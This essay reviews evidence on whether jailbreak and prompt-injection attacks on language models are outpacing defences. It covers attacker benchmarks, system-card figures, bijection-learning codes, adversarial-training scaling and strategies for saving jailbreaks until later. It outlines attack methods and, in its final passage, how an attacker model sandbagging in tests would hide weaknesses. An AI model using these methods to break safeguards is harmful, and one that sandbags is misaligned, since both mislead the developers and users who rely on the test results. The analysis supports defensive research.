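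A bank and a software company could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same upgrade. Franco's categories range from 28 to 599 requests, and a collection with more hacking requests and fewer fraud requests would have made Fable 5.1 look better and Opus 4.8 look worse.

Attacks that used fixed disguises almost always failed against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco sent each model nearly 47,000 requests using disguises that had been public for years, such as simple ciphers, role-play templates and splitting a request into pieces. Only 80 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%).

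### Older attacks on newer Llama and GPT models

*JailMeter* tested fixed attacks like these on a longer series of releases. Huang and colleagues wrote 60 harmful questions, applied 11 published jailbreak methods to each, and sent the resulting 660 attacks to four Llama models and eight GPT models. Attack success rates were generally lower for newer models, most clearly within a single family. Huang and colleagues attribute this decline to better safety training. It agrees with the downward trend that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to their targets.

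The judge was stricter than most and counted a reply as a successful attack only if it completely answered the original question. It agreed with human labels on about 95% of a test set of 330 replies. Several methods scored far below the success rates in their original papers, often because the attack had drifted so far from the original question that the target answered a different one.

*JailMeter* fills only the old-attacker row of the grid. Huang and colleagues wrote the attacks with Llama-2-7B or GPT-4o-mini, and used one of these two as the practice target when a method needed one. Their collection includes PAIR and Crescendo, which normally adapt to the model they are attacking, but the newer models received attacks prepared on an older model. The results are good evidence that old jailbreaks work less well on newer models, but much weaker evidence of how those models would fare against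 a current attacker that can read their replies.

Results for one product, GPT-4o, suggest that adaptive attacks also become less effective against newer releases. TAP reportedly jailbroke an early release on 94% of requests. Huang, Li and Tang (2025), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, ran TAP against the August 2024 release and succeeded on 34%. They attribute the drop to stronger safety tuning in the later release. Some of it must also come from their judging, since people checked each apparent success and threw out the false ones.

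Franco's results conflict with these less than they seem to. The attacks that failed on the 2026 models mostly used old ways of disguising requests, whereas the successful ones were new messages written by a recent model, so Fable 5.1 could not have been trained on them.

### Fixed attacks in successive system cards

Developers also publish attack results for each new model, which should provide the longest record of progress. Most of these results are about prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal training. OpenAI used the same version of GPT-Red to attack each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, and its success rate fell with each one. Anthropic has used several tests, which have changed along with its models.

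The longest series of results uses attacks from Gray Swan's public prompt-injection competitions. In 2025, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. By July 2026, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, according to Schneier on Security. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts.

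These figures suggest large progress, but they don't all come from the same version of the benchmark. For the last figure, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic left its blocking classifiers switched on. Opus 5 scored 4.8% on the new version, up from 2.0%. On that version, Fable 5.1 cut the risk by almost four-fifths compared with Opus 5. Comparing the lowest published figure for each model would make the reduction look like only half.

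In this benchmark, Gray Swan replays 1,804 human-written attacks that had worked on several models, rather than writing new ones for each model. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic reports only models that the competitors had not targeted, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. Anthropic warns, however, that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

### Two versions of a trained attacker

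Gray Swan also uses reinforcement learning, search and advice from human experts to train Shade, an automated attacker that makes indirect prompt injections. It trains Shade against older Claude models in a set of test scenarios, then runs it unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

When Fable 5.1 came out, Gray Swan had two versions of Shade for coding. The newer one had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic published results for both versions against each of four models. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one successful attempt. All four models could reason before answering, and Anthropic had switched off its extra detector for injected instructions.

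| Target | Older Shade | Newer Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) |

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 performed almost the same against the older Shade attacker, but Fable 5.1 did much better against the newer one. When both the attacker and the target model change, the rate rises from 9.70% to 56.87%. The choice of attacker can also reverse a ranking. Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5 against the older Shade but slightly less safe against the newer one.

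Sonnet 5 resisted attacks best in both columns, though Anthropic describes its Opus and Mythos classes as more capable. If resistance rose with general capability, models in those classes would be expected to resist better than Sonnet 5.

### Which model answered?

The results for the Fable models need more careful interpretation because another model gave most of the answers. A classifier in front of Fable 5.1 passes requests it flags as possibly involving hacking to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the older Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5. With the newer Shade it answered about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests.

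In the two Fable 5.1 tests, all the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in the first test and 2,826 in the second, and none of those attacks worked. But it might not have withstood all the others, because the classifier picked out the requests that looked most like hacking and may have left Fable 5.1 with the milder attacks.

The fallback allows a fairly clean comparison of the two attackers. The older Shade succeeded in 9.77% of its attempts that reached Opus 4.8. For the newer Shade, the rate works out to nearly 90%, since Opus 4.8 answered 64% of the requests and successes against it made up 56.87% of all attempts. Both versions attacked the same model with the same training, so most of the increase must come from the attacker.

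A customer who chose the newest model for coding could receive most of their answers from an older and much weaker one. Anthropic's detector reduced the newer Shade's success rate to 12.80% against Fable 5.1 and 34.09% against Fable 5. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Changes like this also make it hard to compare results across system cards. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the card published with Fable 5 in June gave adaptive coding attacks a success rate of 0.41% against that model, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The later card gives a rate of 9.70% for Fable 5 because it now counts answers from Opus 4.8. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 differed by less than half a percentage point on the same test, but comparing the June figure for Fable 5 with the later figure for Fable 5.1 would make coding attacks appear to have become more than twenty times as successful.

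Anthropic considers the newer Shade a stress test rather than a forecast. A real attacker usually doesn't know an agent's exact task, can't practise on it, and risks detection with every failed attempt. Shade's attack success rates are therefore probably much higher than those in ordinary use. But this doesn't explain why the newer model did so much better than the older one under the same attacker-friendly conditions.

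### Computer use and web browsing

The evidence for improvement is better in computer use, where an agent looks at a screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time in this setting, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. The 78.6% figure matches 11 out of 14 scenarios. Later tests also used 14 scenarios, and Shade broke Fable 5 in six and Fable 5.1 in two.

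The same attacker succeeded in 2.50% of attempts against Fable 5 and 0.07% against Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 answered only a tenth of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, so most of this resistance comes from Fable 5.1 itself. The comparison with February is less reliable because Anthropic doesn't say whether Shade had changed since then.

A model that resists every attack in one browser test can still fail in another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July that attacks on Opus 5 had failed in all 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic then built a new test of 110 environments, with attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7. With safeguards off, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in seven environments, Fable 5.1 in ten and Fable 5 in 18. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack worked against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Because the attacks were not adapted to any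 of these models, even the new test may overstate the models' resistance.

Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model resists instructions planted in web pages and tools better than before, but is more likely to obey malicious instructions in text the user pastes in. This weakness may arise because pasted text is part of the user's own message, which the model has good reason to trust more than a web page.

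Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer safe answers than Opus 5 to single harmful requests, mainly about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it was better than Opus 5 at handling requests about biological weapons but worse at handling those about surveillance and influence operations.

### When capability creates a weakness

Some attacks exploit the target's own ability. Huang, Li and Tang (2025) studied one they call bijection learning. The attacker teaches the target an invented code during the conversation, then makes the harmful request in that code. Only a model that is good at learning from examples can follow the code. A weak model replies with gibberish, which protects it even without safety training.

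The attack needs no attacker model, because a program can generate new codes at random. With up to 20 codes per request, it succeeded on 86.3% of HarmBench requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 82.1% against the less capable Claude 3 Haiku. PAIR succeeded less often against Sonnet (9.7%) than against Haiku (14.3%). Sonnet was harder to persuade, but that didn't protect it from requests written in a form that its safety training hadn't covered.

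Huang, Li and Tang conclude that more capable models are more severely jailbroken, but their success rates support a weaker claim. The difference between Sonnet and Haiku is small for a set of 320 requests, and GPT-4o was jailbroken slightly less often than the smaller GPT-4o mini (59.1% compared with 64.1%). The difficulty of the codes provides stronger evidence. Simple codes worked best on weaker models, while stronger models could follow harder ones. Capability seems to make this kind of attack possible, but safety training still affects how often it succeeds.

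*JailMeter* found a similar pattern in other jailbreaks. Attacks sometimes succeeded less often against small models than against large ones because the small models couldn't follow the complicated instructions and went off topic. Making such a model more capable without more safety training could raise the attack success rate against it.

Developers appear to have dealt with the simplest attacks of this type. The fixed disguises that failed against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 included standard encodings, which models learn in training and developers can anticipate. A code invented for a single conversation is harder to prepare for, and Franco's tests didn't include one.

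## Whether attack is outpacing defence

The claim that attack is outpacing defence can mean any of four things:

- The newest attackers succeed more often against the newest targets than earlier attackers did against the targets of their own time.
- The newest attackers succeed more often against models already in service.
- A successful attack costs less than it used to.
- An extra unit of computation adds more to attack than to defence.

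Whether attack is outpacing defence can depend on the measure. Suppose last year's attacker succeeded on 10% of attempts against last year's target, and this year's attacker succeeds on 30% against the same target but only 8% against its replacement. Companies that still run the old model are in more danger than last year, while companies that upgraded are in less. If an attempt cost $1 last year and costs 20 cents now, the average cost of a successful attack has fallen from $10 for last year's pair to $2.50 for this year's, even though a smaller share of attempts succeed.

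In real measurements, too, the computation an attack needs can change much more than its success rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried a simple attack that picks at random from eight well-known disguises for a harmful request. Within ten attempts, it succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 94% against a model 14 times the size. But the computation needed to succeed on half the requests rose 2.8 times, partly because a larger model takes more computation to run.

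How much each side gains from computation depends on how much it uses. Attackers could gain more than a developer from each doubling of their computing budget and still fall behind if the developer's budget doubles more often.

### Five premises

The broadest version of the claim is that attackers will keep gaining on defenders as AI advances. It rests on five premises:

1. AI progress makes attackers more skilful.
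2. It also makes targets more resistant, but by less.
3. People who intend misuse can obtain strong attackers.
4. Developers cannot find the weaknesses first by using attackers that are as good or better.
5. The pattern will hold for far more capable systems.

The narrower claim that models already in service are becoming easier to break requires far fewer assumptions. A model's resistance will decline if attacker models improve, misusers can obtain them, and nobody updates the model, no matter how good its successors are.

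### Better attackers

The evidence that attackers are improving is strong. Panfilov and colleagues tested 22 attackers and found that those with greater general capability succeeded more often. Their comparison of methods also suggests that some apparent advances in technique came from using a better attacking model. With the same number of attempts, PAP and Crescendo did worse overall than the older PAIR and TAP, though they did better against the most resistant targets. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker.

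A sceptic could reply that attackers trained against one model may need retraining for each new release. Panfilov and colleagues cite evidence that such attackers often transfer poorly to newer models.

Retraining an attacker can make it much more successful, however. Gray Swan's newer version of Shade succeeded on nearly 90% of the attempts that reached Opus 4.8, compared with about 10% for the older version. The attempts were prompt injections under conditions that favoured the attacker, so the size of the gain may not carry over to jailbreaks.

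### Attack compute against adversarial training

It is harder to show that resistance improves less than attack does, because a study has to strengthen both sides and compare the gains. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by varying how much computation each side used. They studied two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion).

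Most of the models acted as classifiers, which sort texts into categories, such as spam and not spam. The six classification tasks also included judging film reviews and checking whether two passwords match. An attack succeeded if it made a model misclassify a text that the model had classified correctly. This measure needs no judge, and even very small models can do the tasks.

The attacks added a short string to each text. The researchers used GCG, BEAST (a black-box method that built the string piece by piece), and a baseline that tried random strings.

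Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total.

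To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time against a model with a given amount of adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the trend for each model was a line. If *D* is the computation spent on adversarial training and *A* is the computation the attacker needs for each text, a straight line means that

*A* = *c* · *D*^*s*,

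where *c* is a constant and *s* is the slope. With a slope of 1, doubling the adversarial training would force the attacker to double its computation too. On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every model size.

With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, doubling the adversarial training would make the attacker spend only 1.41 times as much to succeed 2% of the time. An attacker that also doubled its spending would therefore succeed more often. To hold that attacker at 2%, the developer would have to quadruple its spending on adversarial training.

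Howe and colleagues conclude that, for a model of any given size in their experiments, attackers outpace defenders when both double their computation. But they think defenders may gain the advantage in the long run as models grow. When developers used the same fraction of each model's original training computation for adversarial training, attackers needed a larger fraction to break larger models. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computation than defending it.

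None of the attackers in Howe and colleagues' study was a language model, and the researchers gave adversarial training only to classifiers. They also tested refusals in Qwen2.5 chat models and found that larger models resisted GCG better, probably because of the safety training they had already received. But that test can't show how further adversarial training compares with further attack. A trend measured using attacks made of character strings may also not hold for attackers that use persuasion. Howe and colleagues note that methods that use less compute to generate attacks for training could shift the balance towards defence.

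A developer runs adversarial training once per model, while an attacker in this experiment has to run a new attack for every text. Someone who wants a thousand harmful answers might have to run a thousand attacks, unless one jailbreak works on many requests. Doubling the attack budget could therefore cost far more or far less in total than doubling the training budget.

### Resistance lost in later training

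Newer work on refusals shows that a model can become less resistant to attack as its developer improves it. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, at four stages of its training. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps.

| Stage of training | PAIR | Random choice of known disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 100% | 100% |
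| After imitating good answers | 42% | 50% |
| After learning from preferred answers | 75% | 67% |
| After rewards for answers that a program can check | 79% | 90% |

The model was most resistant to attack after the first stage of post-training, but developers usually release the final version. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the last two stages covered few attacks and may have given careful refusals a lower priority. This favours the view that attack is outpacing defence, because making a model more useful can undo some of its protection. But developers could avoid much of the loss by testing resistance after every stage and restoring what later stages removed.

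Safety training can also leave gaps. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that after extra safety training, Qwen3-4B took more computation to break with disguised harassment requests. But on cybercrime and other illegal activities, the same attack achieved more success per unit of computation than it had against the original model.

### More time to reason

Developers can also give a reasoning model more computation when it answers, so that it has longer to check a suspicious request against its instructions. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this defence on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They added no adversarial training for the tasks and didn't tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

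Many of the tests had an unambiguous right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text in which the attacker tried to make it give a different number. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened with prompt injections on web pages in most settings.

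Harmful requests were harder to defend against. Reasoning for longer helped against a fixed set of 35 published jailbreaks, but made little difference against an attacker model that could revise its prompts up to 25 times, which consistently succeeded within a few attempts. The attacker usually removed the signs of bad intent and asked for general information on the same subject. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policies, because many of the answers may not have broken any rule.

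That explanation describes the model's behaviour fairly, but the risk remains. If the general information is enough to help someone do harm, an attacker doesn't need to make the model break a rule. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge applying the law. More time to think can help the model apply its rules better, but it can't close loopholes in them.

Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it would do. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings, roughly 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the number of attempts burdens a person much more than it does an automated attacker.

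Reasoning also gives attackers something new to exploit. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attack could make o1-mini easier to fool by getting it to think less. A monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. Unusually long reasoning could also be a bad sign, since attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned for far longer than normal for its setting.

Later studies found that the benefit of extra reasoning depends on the model and on what the attacker can see. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in robustness with smaller open models, but extra reasoning made the models less robust when attackers could read the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, because adversarial training helps the model apply its instructions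 to unfamiliar attacks. A developer that neglects adversarial training may therefore gain little from letting its model reason for longer.

It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from longer reasoning, since both can use it. Defenders must also run the extra reasoning on ordinary requests, although it usually improves those answers too. It is plausible that models' resistance to some attacks improves less than their ability to carry them out, but this is unproven as a general rule. Kritz and colleagues found rising success rates when three companies' models attacked themselves, but results for recent releases show both rises and falls.

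### Access to strong attackers

People who want to misuse language models can easily get a somewhat capable attacker, because anyone can bypass the safety training of an open-weight model. The main objection is that they still can't get the best attackers, since OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private and closed models often refuse to attack other models.

An attacker can be somewhat less capable than its target and still be useful. In the experiments by Panfilov and colleagues, the success rate stayed at or below 20% only when the attacker was more than 3.5 logits less capable than the target. An attacker that scored 20% on MMLU-Pro would be about that far behind a target that scored 89%. On this measure, open models would have to fall very far behind before they stopped being a threat, at least to targets with ordinary safety training.

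Attacks developed on a small model can have limited success against a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to find attack strings on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, then tried them on Qwen3-8B. The strings worked on 15% of requests, and the rate levelled off as the researchers used more computation on the small model.

Open models also change what an attacker gains from breaking a closed one. In a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic compares the help a jailbreak provides with the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. Jailbreaking a model to find the flaw before any other tool could would have been severe. Doing the same today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

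As freely available models improve, breaking an old closed model gives attackers less that they couldn't already get. This weakens the case for worrying about older models still in use, but it isn't very reassuring if attackers can now get the same harmful help elsewhere.

### Who moves last

A developer has to build defences before knowing every attack they will face, while an attacker can study the finished product. As Ehghaghi and colleagues recount, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke twelve published defences by tailoring attacks to them, although the defences' reported failure rates in earlier tests were near zero.

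Adversarial training has the same weakness, because it protects best against the kinds of attack a developer expects. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers to resist attack strings at the end of a text. When they moved the strings to 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When the strings came at the beginning, no model resisted them reliably.

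Developers have large advantages. They can attack a model for months before anyone else has access to it, inspect its weights and private reasoning, and query it as much as their budget allows. GPT-Red shows that a developer can also have a better attacker than most outsiders. The fourth premise, as stated, is therefore false for at least one company. A weaker version still holds, that a developer with a better attacker and a head start will miss some weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards even after the company's extensive search, though the institute's testers had help that ordinary attackers lack.

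Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

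Access resumed on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Even so, outsiders had found within days a weakness that the developer had missed.

The case also shows that the defender can sometimes move last, because a company that hosts its own model can respond to a jailbreak by adding a filter, retraining the model or withdrawing it. The outcome then depends partly on whether the company learns of the jailbreak before someone does serious harm with it.

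After a developer releases a model's weights, it can publish a safer version but can't recall or patch the copies people already have. Those copies keep their original safety training, even against attacks developed later. Someone who controls a copy can also change the weights to remove its safety training instead of jailbreaking it. Defence still matters when a business runs an open model for its customers, since the customers can't change the weights. The business can add filters or switch to a newer version, but it has to keep up with new attacks. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

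### Jailbreaks saved for later

Developers can respond only to attacks they know about. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, argues that some attackers may keep a working jailbreak secret until a more capable model makes it more valuable. Using it now could expose it, but the developer may block it anyway while the attacker waits.

The post describes this choice with a simple model. Suppose the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, while the capability of AI models doubles every *τ* months. Each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The expected value of waiting *Δ* months is then

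*U*(*Δ*) = 2^(−*Δ*/*h*) · (1 + *Δ*/*τ*),

and the best time to wait is

*Δ** = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*,

or zero if that number is negative.

The post sets *τ* to 4.3 months, the recent doubling time in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the nonprofit METR. Waiting then increases the expected value if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. With a half-life of six months, the best delay is about 4.4 months, which raises the expected value by 22%. With a half-life of a year, the best delay is 13 months and the expected value almost doubles.

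If attackers behave this way, the jailbreaks seen so far make current safeguards look stronger than they are. But nobody has measured the half-life of secret jailbreaks. Old public disguises almost always failed against Fable 5, which suggests that published methods don't last long, though a secret one could last longer. The model also assumes that the attacker uses the jailbreak at a single chosen time, and it ignores the benefits of getting money or information sooner. An attacker who has an immediate aim, or who expects a rival to expose the method, would have less reason to wait.

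Developers can make a saved jailbreak less useful by finding it independently, which is one purpose of automated red teaming. They can't count on finding every saved jailbreak, so a low rate of observed attacks is weak evidence that a model is secure.

### Far more capable systems

Forecasts for much more capable systems reach opposite conclusions. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI company releases a powerful model in July 2027. The model could help amateurs design a biological weapon, but it is "extremely robust to jailbreaks", so terrorists can't make much use of it while it runs on the company's servers. A month later, the company assures the US president that it has eliminated the jailbreaks typical of earlier models.

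Panfilov and colleagues describe the scenario as a future in which AI systems are impossible to jailbreak, and they point out that it offers no empirical evidence for this. The scenario's wording, "extremely robust", is more cautious and leaves room for rare failures. The protection also depends on keeping the weights secure. The government in the scenario believes there is a significant chance that terrorists could destroy civilisation if they obtained the weights.

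Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. Goertzel argues in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing* that developers can only push the risk as low as possible and keep it there under attack. A related view is that a fixed defence will always face a stronger attacker later, because attackers keep improving.

The scenario and the view about fixed defences conflict only if someone claims that a defence will last indefinitely without changes. A model could resist every attacker available in July 2027 and still be broken by one built two years later. It could also remain secure for its whole working life if the company kept updating its safeguards or retired it soon enough.

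To support the expectation that models will become extremely robust, developers would have to show that resistance grows faster than attack skill over several generations. Testers would need to train new attackers against each finished model and give them enough attempts to reveal rare failures. The models would also have to resist kinds of attack that their developers hadn't anticipated. Requests for information with both peaceful and harmful uses may be the hardest case, because a carefully worded one gives even a very capable model no sign of bad intent.

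Showing that every fixed defence will eventually fail would require evidence that attackers keep gaining on it instead of reaching a limit. Shade's improvement against Opus 4.8 fits that view, but four early Llama models are partial counterexamples. In tests by Panfilov and colleagues, they remained unusually resistant even to attackers far more capable than themselves. Some of that resistance may have come with a tendency to refuse harmless requests, as Llama 2 was known to do. Zeng and colleagues' persuasion attack also succeeded against one of these models on most requests, so its resistance didn't extend to all attackers.

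Current trends are a poor basis for choosing between these forecasts. If the shift that Howe and colleagues measured continued, attackers' present advantage would shrink and eventually reverse. That would contradict the fifth premise even if the second premise is true today. But they measured the shift in classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether it holds for much larger models that converse and use tools.

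Greater capability may also make the developer's own tests less reliable. Panfilov and colleagues expect automated attackers to become the main tool for testing future models, and they warn that sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, is a growing problem. An attacker model that sandbagged would make its target look more secure than it was. The developer would then gain less from its private access and head start, which help only if its attackers perform as well as they can.
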